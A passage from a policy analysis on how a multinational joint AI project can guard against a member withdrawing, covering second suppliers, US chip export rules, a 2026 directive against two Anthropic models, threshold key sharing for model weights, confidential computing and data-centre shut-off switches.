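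Dividing the sectors between two makers gave incomplete protection, because the ITER reactor needs every sector. If either maker had left, there would have been a gap until the other could fill it. Dividing the work also required separate tooling and separate approval for each factory, and parts from different makers had to fit together. In 2022 ITER announced that the edges of the first sectors deviated from their design and would need repair before welding.

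ITER's later cost increases also reflect other defects, design changes and delays, so they do not show how much splitting the work cost. An AI project should get its own quote. Splitting will probably cost less for tasks such as safety testing, where two teams can work independently, than for parts that must be welded together.

### When to pay for a second source

The basic rule is to buy a second source when

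*probability of losing the first × damage avoided > price of the second*.

A 10 per cent chance of a delay costing $20 billion justifies spending up to $2 billion on a second source. The probability and the price of the second source must cover the same period, and the $20 billion should include only losses that the second source would prevent.

In the worked example, E supplies all of the safety testing. Its departure after two years would cost $13 billion, made up of $6 billion in lost dues and $7 billion from a 12-month delay and an emergency replacement. A second testing team would save the $7 billion but not the dues. A team that cost $0.3 billion over the remaining three years would be worth having if the chance of E leaving were above 4.3 per cent.

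A cheaper measure may be better. Suppose that for $50 million the project could write down E's methods and train a few testers from other members, so that replacing E took 8 months instead of 14. The shorter delay would save $3 billion if E withdrew, so the measure would be worthwhile if the probability of withdrawal were above 1.7 per cent. The full team would then save a further $4 billion for another $250 million, which would be worthwhile only if that probability were above 6.25 per cent.

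Nobody can know the chance that a government will leave within three years, but if the members work backwards from the price, they need only agree on whether that chance is above or below 6.25 per cent. If their estimates run from 3 to 15 per cent, they can take the cheap measure at once and pay for the full team when E starts asking for discounts. Waiting works only if this warning leaves enough time to hire and train people. When a departure could end the project, the members may reasonably pay more than the rule allows, because they will face too few such risks for the results to average out.

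The calculation changes again if adding a second supplier affects E's chance of leaving. With E as the only supplier, a 10 per cent chance of losing $13 billion gives an expected loss of $1.3 billion. With a second team, the members pay $0.3 billion and still risk losing $6 billion in dues. If E's chance of leaving stays at 10 per cent, the expected total is $0.9 billion, so the team is worth paying for. But E may have joined for the standing of being the only tester, and may care less about staying once it has a rival. If its chance of leaving rose to 20 per cent, the expected total would be $1.5 billion, and the project would do better without the second team. The two options have the same expected cost if the second team raises E's chance of leaving to 16.7 per cent.

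A second source could also make E more likely to stay, because E would gain less by threatening to leave. The International Space Station offers mild support for this. After Crew Dragon ended NASA's need to buy Soyuz seats, Russia stayed and twice extended its commitment, although it still supplied most of the station's propulsion.

### Choosing among four arrangements

A project can combine a second source with other ways of handling dependence.

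| Arrangement | Where it suits | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Both sides need each other's work continuously | Each side must tolerate the other's faults | One side builds a substitute, or its leaders ignore the loss |
| Duplicated supply | Several members can learn the task | Extra staff, tools and approval tests | Both suppliers need the same input or follow the same ally |
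| Stockpile | The supply is a physical good that keeps | Storage, and money tied up in ageing goods | Stocks run out before a replacement is ready |
| Dependence that expires on a set date | Others can take over in a known time | A substitute, while the first supplier is still working | The substitute is late |

Mutual dependence is cheap, and it is the only one of the four options that gives the supplier a reason to stay. But it can weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Once Russia has its own working space station, it will lose less by leaving the International Space Station partnership. Members of an AI project should therefore repeat the audit whenever one of them builds its own substitute for something the project provides.

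Stockpiles are the easiest arrangement to price. In the worked project, a month's delay costs $0.5 billion, so with a 10 per cent chance of losing the supplier, each extra month of stock is worth up to $50 million. Extra stock stops helping once another missing contribution is holding up the project. Stockpiling is most relevant to chips and spare parts, because no one can stockpile an inspector's judgement or next year's export licence.

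An end date for relying on one member suits know-how, because the first supplier can train its successors. The date has little effect unless someone funds a substitute from the start. NASA relied on seats on Russian spacecraft for nine years, and its own propulsion module never flew. The supplier may also press its demands before the date, while it still has something to withhold. A project can reduce that risk by transferring the work in stages and holding back part of the supplier's reward until the transfer is complete.

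### A dominant member that nobody can bind

These arrangements are least useful against a member like A, the worked project's main source of money, computing and chips. If A left after two years, it would save $24 billion in dues and keep a copy of the weights. A hostage would have to be worth more to A than the dues, the weights and whatever A hoped to gain by continuing alone. A could deposit its remaining dues in advance, but it would have reason to fear that the other five would invent a breach and keep them. If the deposit were held in A's banks or currency, the other five could reasonably worry about its safety.

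A more basic difficulty is that mutual dependence may not restrain a government that does not consider what it would lose. In June 2026, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had given institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If so, more mutual dependence would not have helped. Leicht concludes that interdependence does not truly bind such an administration.

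That conclusion may be too strong. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Leicht still regards drawing the American AI industry into mutual dependence as the best hope for allies. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to look for chokepoints of their own, which they consider valuable in almost every future they examine. Farrell and Newman's internet case suggests that domestic law can also restrain a government, since one that lacks the legal power to cut others off cannot use the hub to do so. A's own legislation may therefore protect the project better than a treaty penalty.

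In the worked project, D's chip-factory machines appear to give it such a chokepoint, but A, its ally, can pressure it through trade or defence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites a model in which a dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships to extract concessions. Offers can also work. Leicht expects the United States to tempt single members out of a rival coalition with data centres and exemptions from export controls, and he wants members to commit most of their resources irrevocably in advance. Such commitments could hold a coalition of smaller states together, but A would still control future chip shipments.

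The other five members can therefore reduce what A alone supplies, or accept the risk and estimate its expected cost. The audit put the cost of A's departure at $83 billion, so a 10 per cent chance of departure means an expected loss of $8.3 billion. The five should weigh that loss against what A's membership adds before they sign, while they can still choose to build without A.

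## Preparing for the loss of chips, export licences and hardware support

In the worked example, losing member A's export licences added $32 billion to the project's cost, more than losing either its unpaid dues or the data centres on its soil. Besides licences, a cluster of AI chips needs new designs, factories to make them, software updates, spare parts and proof that each chip is genuine, all from outside. Some of these losses would hurt the project within hours, others only after years.

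### What a cluster needs from outside

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips, and foundries, mainly in Taiwan, manufacture them. The foundries print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies, according to Chatham House. The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decides who may receive the chips.

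A running chip depends on firmware, the basic software stored in the hardware, and on a driver, the program a computer uses to give the chip work. The vendor writes and updates both. Many chips can also prove that they are genuine by signing a message with a secret key that the vendor built into them. A service, usually the vendor's own, confirms the signature. A careful project would run this check before loading its model weights onto a chip.

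The last column of the table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Layer | Who controls it | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly American companies | In one or two years, when the next generation fails to arrive |
| Manufacture | Foundries, and the makers of their machines | In months, once stocks and finished orders run out |
| Export licence | The US government | At once for new shipments; later for installed chips |
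| Firmware and drivers | The chip vendor | Slowly, as faults and security holes stay open |
| Spare parts | The vendor and the licensing government | Gradually, as parts fail |
| Certification of chips | The vendor | Within hours or days, if the project checks online before each job |

The certification service is easy to overlook because it costs almost nothing. If the project releases its weights only to certified chips and the vendor's service stops responding, the project could be unable to use the weights on its own machines. Expiring software keys can also cut off access. In a December 2024 rule, BIS clarified its controls on certain keys that unlock programs such as software tools. If a program needs a new key every year, a user who can't get one loses the program on the renewal date, whatever stocks it holds. A remote shut-off switch in a data centre would cut off access even faster.

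### How American law reaches foreign chips and foreign staff

American export law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan for a data centre in Germany, even if the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made item if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory in which an essential machine is itself the product of such technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, essential machines include those that only test the product, and a machine can count even if it was built outside the United States. Modern chip-making relies so heavily on American tools and software that few advanced chips are likely to fall outside the rule.

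A chip that falls under American law does not always need an export licence. That depends on the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An older version of the rule for advanced AI chips applied to those bound for China or Macau. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, extended it to chips bound for anywhere in the world. The US government has since abandoned most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* but kept the worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An advanced AI chip bound for an allied host state is therefore already under American jurisdiction, and Washington would only need to add a licence requirement to stop it.

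US export controls also apply to sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which is treated as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A Japanese engineer at a laboratory in California may therefore need a licence to read a document that her American colleague can read without one. In a joint AI project, half of the staff at A's sites might be in her position.

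### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The current chip rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Previously, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, and lets the Commerce Secretary name more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities.

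Most allied host states can still buy American chips, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the good news for data centres in those countries. But the rule also applies after delivery. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier project would use.

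Linked data centres count as one, so a joint project could not stay below the threshold by spreading its computing over several host states. According to Holland & Knight, the restriction can also apply when a data centre's customer trains models for a company in a restricted country or provides models to one. A project with no Chinese member could therefore need a licence for its own data centres if it supplied its model to a Chinese firm.

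A host state could also lose supplies because of what companies outside the project do. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion of export controls with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the control system. B could therefore lose chips over a smuggling ring elsewhere in the country, even if its government did nothing wrong inside the project.

The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's standing control on exports of model weights. That gives a project less protection than it seems to, because the US government had already found another way to restrict a model.

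### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

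Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, but left its other models available. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive had not demanded a general shutdown. But a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily sort them by nationality in an evening, especially when other firms have built the model into their own products.

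The reports that allies lost access are accurate. The order made no exception for them, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Union, including its cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off. Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House for a service it had been getting from a company. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes how politicians from several rival camps in France and the Netherlands responded by calling for Europe to have its own AI.

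The government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report the terms in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new model to government-approved partners under pressure from the administration.

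The episode shows that a joint project depends heavily on whose law governs the organisation that runs the model. If a company in A ran the model, A could shut the other five members out of a system they had paid for, within hours and without leaving the project or breaking off relations. A's motive might have nothing to do with them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

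The episode provides little evidence about chip supply, because the order restricted access to two models and did not stop chip shipments or disable anyone's hardware. The interruption lasted 18 days, so it also doesn't show how a project would cope with a two-year interruption. The order's legal basis is uncertain too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and Ghaffary and Eastland note doubts about whether the law allows it. A court might have rejected the order, but probably not within days.

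Russia is the better precedent for chips. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* records that BIS announced a version of the rule aimed at Russia less than 24 hours after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The law can therefore change in a day, though machines already running lose their value much more slowly.

### How fast a frozen cluster falls behind

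A cluster is frozen if it can get no new chips. It keeps working, but competitors keep growing. Suppose that a cluster can support the largest training runs in the world on the day of the cut-off, and that the computing used for such runs grows fivefold a year. After *t* years the cluster stands at

*1 / 5<sup>t</sup>*

of frontier scale, which is one fifth after 12 months and one twenty-fifth after 24.

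Failing chips make this worse, but not by much. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts the failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faulty chip memory another 72 times. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, 1.3 per cent of the chips would have been lost in 54 days, a rate of about 9 per cent a year. The real rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because some faults clear after a restart. Older chips may fail more often.

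| | At the cut-off | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips still working without spares | 100% | 91% | 83% |
| Share of frontier scale, if no chip fails | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of frontier scale, without spares | 100% | 18% | 3.3% |

Even if chips failed at twice that rate, two thirds of them would still work after two years. The lack of new chips is much more harmful than the lack of spares.

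Growth might also slow. Abecassis and colleagues' projection implies that training costs will grow about 2.4 times a year. Computing power should grow faster, since newer chips do more for the same money. But even if it grew only 2.4 times a year, the frozen cluster would fall to 42 per cent of frontier scale after one year and 17 per cent after two.

These shares measure computing, but a model's quality also depends on other things. Researchers can find more efficient methods, and a project can train for longer. A year-long run uses four times as much computing as a three-month run on the same machines, but finishes nine months later. The cluster can also keep running existing models for as long as its chips last.

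In the worked project, B and C host only half of the computing. If A withdrew its half and stopped all chip exports, the remaining members would start at 50 per cent and fall to about 9 per cent after a year and 1.7 per cent after two. They could plausibly finish one more competitive model if they were already training it, but would then need another source of chips.

### What the remedies would buy

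A could license all the chips in the five-year plan before anyone pays for a data centre. This would take little effort, and A could then no longer stall the project by leaving applications unanswered. It would have to revoke a licence openly. But a licence binds A only as far as A's own law does. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can now need new American permission if their use changes. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), also in National Law Review, reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims a 2023 rule had always covered some rented computing, which surprised companies that had read it differently.

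Licensing policy can loosen as well. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia H200-class chips to China. A licence therefore indicates A's likely policy but doesn't guarantee it, so members should take delivery early. The project could also pay A's companies in stages as the chips arrive, so that they would lose revenue if A cut off supply.

**Spares in several states.** If replacing A's half of the computing costs $15 billion, the other half is worth about the same, and replacing the 17 per cent of it that might fail over two years would cost about $2.6 billion. With a working life of four years, the spare chips would lose roughly $0.65 billion of value a year in storage. That is a lot to spend to keep the project at 4 per cent of the frontier instead of 3.3 per cent.

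Smaller parts are better value, because a failed power supply, cooling pump or network switch can idle many working chips. Setting aside 1 per cent of the hardware's value for such parts would cost $150 million. The project should store them beside the machines in both host states. Sending a part from B to C can count as a re-export under American law, so a single central store might become unusable when the project needed it. The United States has a special provision for replacement parts, but BIS bars their shipment to one group of heavily sanctioned countries and could extend that ban.

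**A second chip architecture.** The project could write its software to run on two families of chips. This protects it if one vendor fails or raises its prices, but offers little protection against A if both vendors are American, as Nvidia and AMD are. A chip designed elsewhere would still need a foundry, and the foreign direct product rule probably covers the foundry's output. Under the November rule, foundries also need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved list or qualifies as authorised, according to Holland & Knight. Only designers based in Taiwan or two groups of favoured countries can qualify as authorised, which excludes those based in Israel.

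Only a truly independent supplier would therefore solve the problem completely, and the audit estimated that this would take $20 billion and 48 months. Having the supplier ready in advance would cut the cost of A's departure from $83 billion to $51 billion, so the investment would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing A were above 62.5 per cent. A smaller step looks more reasonable. If spending $1 billion now on designs and software reduced the wait from 48 months to 36, it would save $6 billion in the event of A's departure, and would be worthwhile if the chance of that were above about 17 per cent.

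**Firmware in escrow.** The vendor could deposit its firmware with a neutral holder, who would release it if support stopped. Modern chips generally accept only firmware that carries the vendor's digital signature, so the deposit would have to include the signing key as well as the source code. Few vendors would hand over the key, since a thief could use it against all their customers. A's government might also treat the deposit as an export. A project can get part of the benefit at little expense by keeping tested copies of every driver and firmware version, and by negotiating for a local service that can certify its chips without contacting the vendor. It should rehearse the loss of support by disconnecting one site from the vendor for a week.

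**Counter-leverage.** D could threaten to withhold its chip-factory machines if A cut off the project. ASML is the real-world counterpart, and Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* concludes, from interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' export-control negotiations, that it gives the Netherlands little leverage in isolation. The worked project suggests one reason. The foundries could keep going for 18 months without D, whereas A could block new chips at once and, within hours, cut off a model that its companies ran. D would have to keep up its threat for those 18 months while A put pressure on it in trade and defence. D's machines may also contain enough American technology to fall under A's law.

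guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints in a coalition and bargain jointly for access to frontier AI. If several suppliers acted together, A would find it harder to pick off one of them. Nobody has properly tried this, as the essay admits, and a coalition in which each member waits for another to make the first sacrifice would have no more leverage than D alone.

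### Staying close to the United States or building apart from it

Some writers think the safest protection is to be useful to Washington. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, and that the allies should help and use this need as leverage. The argument has force for chips, because a project that avoided American technology would give up the best hardware immediately in order to avoid losing it later. It would also invite the pressure it was meant to avoid. Leicht expects Washington to respond to a rival coalition by threatening its members' trade and security cooperation as well as their AI supplies.

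Being useful to the United States has not secured reliable access to its technology. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. The National lists Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the members. It reports that 35 countries signed the group's declaration on AI opportunity on 25 June 2026, while the order against Anthropic's models was still in force. Asked about that order, the State Department said that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible aims. The November rule then placed new licence requirements on chips for Singapore and, on Holland & Knight's reading, the Emirates, and excluded Israeli designers from authorised status.

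Leicht would still prefer mutual dependence if it worked, but he thinks such volatility is a reason to consider building separately. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could form a first coalition at short notice, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection. Japan and South Korea also hold important positions in the chip supply chain, so the coalition would have much less leverage without them. He also points out that even well-funded American companies have struggled to stay near the frontier.

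Both sides' arguments apply more to some layers than to others. Separation is most expensive and least effective for chips, because American law applies to them anywhere in the world. It achieves more when members can run the model themselves. If the members of a joint project had held their own copy of Fable's weights on their own machines in June, with a local way to certify the chips, an order to the American company would not have switched that copy off. The US government might still have called its continued use illegal, and the members would then have had to choose between using the model and receiving the next shipment of chips. It makes sense for B and C to buy A's chips for as long as A will sell them, and to make sure beforehand that they can run the finished model without A's help.

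## Guarding data centres and model weights against seizure by a member

The designer of a joint AI project has to guard against a departing member taking the model weights and against a host state keeping the machines on its soil and locking everyone else out. Giving members their own copies of the weights protects them from a lock-out but makes theft easier, since any of them can leave with the model. A single well-guarded copy is harder to steal but leaves members more exposed to a lock-out by the host.

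Theft of model weights is hard to undo. A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so a thief can hide the machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A member without a data centre could also build one quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a frontier data centre built in about four months, and gives 12 months as the shortest planned build time for a one-gigawatt site. D, E or F would still have to obtain the chips.

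### Who can run the model the next day

The table compares five custody arrangements in the worked project, assuming that A seizes the machines on its soil if it leaves and that E has none to seize.

| Arrangement | Who can run the current model after E leaves | Who can run it after A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian, located in A | The remaining members, through A | A alone |
| A full copy for each member | Everyone with chips, including E if it obtains some | A, B and C |
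| A controlled service, run from A | The remaining members | A alone |
| Encrypted weights under a shared key | The remaining members | The remaining members, at B's and C's sites; also A, if it captures decrypted weights |
| A licensed older copy for the leaver | The remaining members; E gets only the older model | Depends on the main arrangement; A also gets the older model |

All the members have to trust a single custodian, which probably rules out A. A neutral secretariat would be more acceptable, but its vault would also be on some state's territory, where that state could seize it. Giving each member a full copy of the weights removes the danger of a lock-out, but any member could then leave with them, and outside thieves would have six targets.

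With a controlled service, members send questions to the model and receive answers but never hold the weights. The project can cut off a member that leaves, on the timetable in the exit terms. The arrangement is vulnerable because the operator has to obey its own government, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Giving a departing member a licensed copy of an older model supplements one of the other arrangements. A state that has paid billions will expect something when it leaves, and a legal copy weakens its motive to steal the newest model. As long as freely available models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a year-old copy would give the state little that it could not download. The project should still refuse to hand over a model with dangerous abilities that public models lack, since whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards.

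*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer way to hand over model weights, which would decrypt only inside particular tamper-proof devices. The state holding the devices could use the model privately and permanently, but could not alter it, pass it on or remove its safeguards. No one has built such devices yet. The design also allows for chips that stop working unless they install a firmware update every few months. A departing member would not want to depend on its former partners for updates, so its devices would need a permanent, built-in permission to run that one model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests such permissions for models that have passed safety checks.

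### Splitting a key among the members

Under threshold key sharing, several holders each have a part of a decryption key, and a set number of them must combine their parts to use the key. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of its proposal, suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

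Suppose three members want to split the key 7 so that any two can recover it. They do all the arithmetic modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13.

1. They choose a random slope, say 5, which gives the line *f(x) = 7 + 5x*. The key is the value of the line at *x* = 0.
2. The first member receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 12. The second receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 17, or 4 on the clock. The third receives the value at *x* = 3, which is 22, or 9 on the clock.
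3. They destroy the key and the slope, and keep only the three parts.
4. To recover the key, the first two members compare their parts. The value changes by 4 − 12 = −8 between them, which is 5 on the clock, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from 12 gives 12 − 5 = 7.

The first member cannot learn anything about the key from its part, 12, alone. The key could be 7 with a slope of 5, or 8 with a slope of 4, and each of the 13 possible keys fits exactly one slope. A real key works the same way but can be 78 digits long, which is far too long to guess.

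A rule that requires four parts uses a curve with three random numbers instead of one:

*f(x) = key + ax + bx<sup>2</sup> + cx<sup>3</sup>*.

It takes four points to determine this curve, because three are consistent with every possible key. Whoever creates the key could secretly keep a copy, so the members should use a version of the method that generates the parts jointly, without first assembling the whole key.

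### Four of six in the worked project

Suppose that each of the six members holds one part, and that any four parts open the weights.

| Members that leave | Parts held by those that stay | Can those that stay open the weights? | Can the leavers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes, if any four agree | No |
| 2 | 4 | Yes, if all four agree | No |
| 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 4 | 2 | No | Yes, if all four agree |

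One departure therefore does little harm. If D leaves after A, the other four can still open the weights, but each of them now has a veto. F, which pays 5 per cent of the budget, could withhold its part until the others gave it better terms. A third departure leaves neither side able to open the weights, and either side could then offer a lot to a member willing to switch.

With six holders, a threshold of three would let the project survive three departures, but if the members split evenly, each half could open the weights without the other. Four is the lowest threshold that prevents this. Forethought's rule requires parts from six of the nine founders (two-thirds), so the project could also lose three founders and still open the weights.

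Members that pay more may ask for more parts of the key. If the project divided 20 parts in proportion to the budget, A would hold eight, B four, C three, D and E two each, and F one. A two-thirds rule would require 14 parts. The five members other than A hold only 12, so A could lock them out by leaving. A project can sensibly use budget shares to weight votes on spending, but it should distribute parts of the key according to which departures it needs to survive.

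A departed member's old part remains valid for any copy of the weights locked with the old key. If A leaves with an encrypted copy and later persuades three others to supply their parts, it can open that copy. The remaining members should therefore do the following soon after a departure:

1. Four of them combine their parts and decrypt the weights on a machine they trust.
2. They encrypt the weights with a new key and divide it among the five remaining members, with a new threshold.
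3. They check that the new copies open.
4. They destroy the old copies and their old key parts.

The other five members cannot destroy a copy in A's possession, so destroying their old key parts is more useful. If at least three of the five really destroy theirs, at most three of the original six parts survive, too few to open any old copy again. This protects only weights that A has not already seen decrypted.

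### Why the machines matter as much as the key

A chip can only calculate with decrypted weights, so the project has to decrypt them whenever it runs the model. If A controls an ordinary data centre where the model is running, A can copy the weights from the machines' memory, even if the key is split. The same applies to the machine where the members combine their key parts.

Confidential computing reduces this danger. It is a set of hardware features that isolate a running program from the people who operate the machine. In a joint project it could work as follows:

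1. The site starts software that the members have approved.
2. The chips sign a statement that identifies the software, which is called attestation.
3. At least four members check the statement and send their key parts over an encrypted connection to the protected program.
4. The program combines the parts and decrypts the weights where the operator's own software cannot read them.

Confidential computing no longer slows the machines much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same eight-chip machine with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured models ran about 1–3 per cent slower and poorly configured ones 30–40 per cent slower. Training was 10–13 per cent slower, because the chips constantly exchange data that the hardware has to encrypt. On the worked project's roughly $30 billion of hardware,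 that would be like losing $3–4 billion of chips during training. The true figure could be higher, since a frontier run needs thousands of machines and the experiment did not measure traffic between machines. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they tested only speed, not whether an attacker could break the protection.

Their result updates an earlier objection by Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several AI chips. Confidential computing now works on at least eight chips at a time.

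Members that rely on the protection must trust the chip vendors, whose secret keys are used to authenticate each machine. In Asad and Grunseid's system, the vendors are Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. In the worked project, such vendors would answer to A, which could also interrupt the service that certifies the chips.

Members that rely on attestation must also trust whoever physically holds the machines. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that Intel and AMD do not claim that their processors can withstand active physical tampering. Researchers have intercepted the connection between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, and some physical attacks have extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an unsafe machine look genuine. Attestation also does not show where a machine is,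 although it identifies the software.

Rezabek and colleagues' remedy adds a second certificate, from the company that owns the data centre. They argue that a cloud company would not attack its own machines, because it would lose its customers' trust. This makes sense for a bank that rents computers, but a host state that has decided to seize a data centre does not need the operator's goodwill. The second certificate therefore protects least against the attacker that members of a joint project have most reason to fear. It is more useful against a dishonest employee, or a member whose staff can log in remotely but cannot open the machines.

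Confidential computing also does not prevent a lock-out. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, notes that someone who controls the host machine can deny service at will. A could therefore switch off its data centres without learning what was inside them.

### Spreading the data centres

A treaty can declare the project's sites inviolable, as treaties do for embassies, but a host that seizes a site has already decided to break the treaty. The remaining members are safer if they can continue the project after losing any one site.

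In the worked project, B and C together should be able to run the finished model for all five remaining members. Every member, including D, E and F, can keep an encrypted copy of the weights, since storage is cheap and a copy is useless without the key. If A seizes its sites, the others need to release the key to B's and C's machines, and could plausibly have the model running again within days.

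Training is harder to protect because the newest weights exist only in the machines doing the training. If A seized those machines 80 days into a run and the other members had no copy of the weights, they would lose 80 days of work, worth about $1.3 billion at the project's cost of delay. Sending encrypted copies to B and C every day would reduce that loss to a day's work.

The remaining members would still have fewer chips. Suppose a training run takes 90 days on all of the project's chips. It would take about 180 days on the half hosted by B and C. If A, B and C each hosted a third, the run would take 135 days if any one of them left. An equal split therefore makes A's departure less harmful, but makes losing B or C worse.

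Member A may not accept an equal split of the computing. Forethought puts half in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper and easier to expand there than in most other likely founding countries, and partly to attract Washington to the project. These are real advantages, but hosting the largest site gives a member more power than its votes alone would. If A insists on half, the others should at least require that the final copies of the weights, and enough machines to run them, be kept elsewhere.

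### Shut-off switches held by every founder

Forethought also proposes switches in the data centres that the leaders of all the founding members can use. These are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the machines after the project has built AGI. The proposal does not specify whether one founder could use them alone.

Such a switch could deter a host that wants the machines. The other members would be reluctant to use it before a seizure, because they need the computers themselves. After a seizure they would have already lost them, so A would have good reason to believe the threat. But A's companies sell the chips, so A could replace disabled machines sooner than anyone else, and the switch would mainly gain the others time. It would not deter E from leaving with a stolen copy of the weights, or stop A from running a copy in a data centre outside the project.

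If any member can use the switch alone, it also becomes a means of hold-up. F could threaten to stop the whole project unless the others reduced its dues. Accidents are another problem. Suppose that each of the six members has a 1 per cent chance per year of triggering the switch by mistake, because of a false report, a hacker or a panicking official. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one over five years is

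*1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 26 per cent*.

If the switch destroyed the $15 billion of machines in A, the expected loss from mistakes would be $3.9 billion. A temporary stop would cost far less. It seems reasonable to let any one member pause the machines for a day, with a limit on repeated use, and to require four members for anything permanent. Four members could still make the same mistake if they all relied on the same false report.

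The newsletter edition of Forethought's proposal concedes that the United States might reject shared switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. Whether this deters A depends on where each member's chips are. If A owned 40 per cent of the example project's chips and kept them all at home, the others could destroy only a fifth of the machines on A's soil. If each site instead held the same mix of members' chips, the others could destroy 60 per cent of what A had seized. A could then destroy its own 40 per cent of the machines in B and C. If both sides did so, A would have 20 per cent of the project's original computing and the others would have 30 per cent.

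A host could probably disable a simple shutdown switch. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility's operator can cut power to all of its chips from a single point, which makes a shutdown easy while inspectors control the building. After a seizure, the host's engineers control that point. They can block a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the network, or turn the power back on.

A dead man's switch is harder to defeat, because the machines stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits on each chip require a fresh digital licence and halt the chip when their allowance runs out. Cutting the network would only make the shutdown come sooner. A well-equipped state could physically alter individual chips to bypass the circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. Ansari considers a flaw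 inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger, and in the worked project A's firms are best placed to insert one.

### Joint control of the chips

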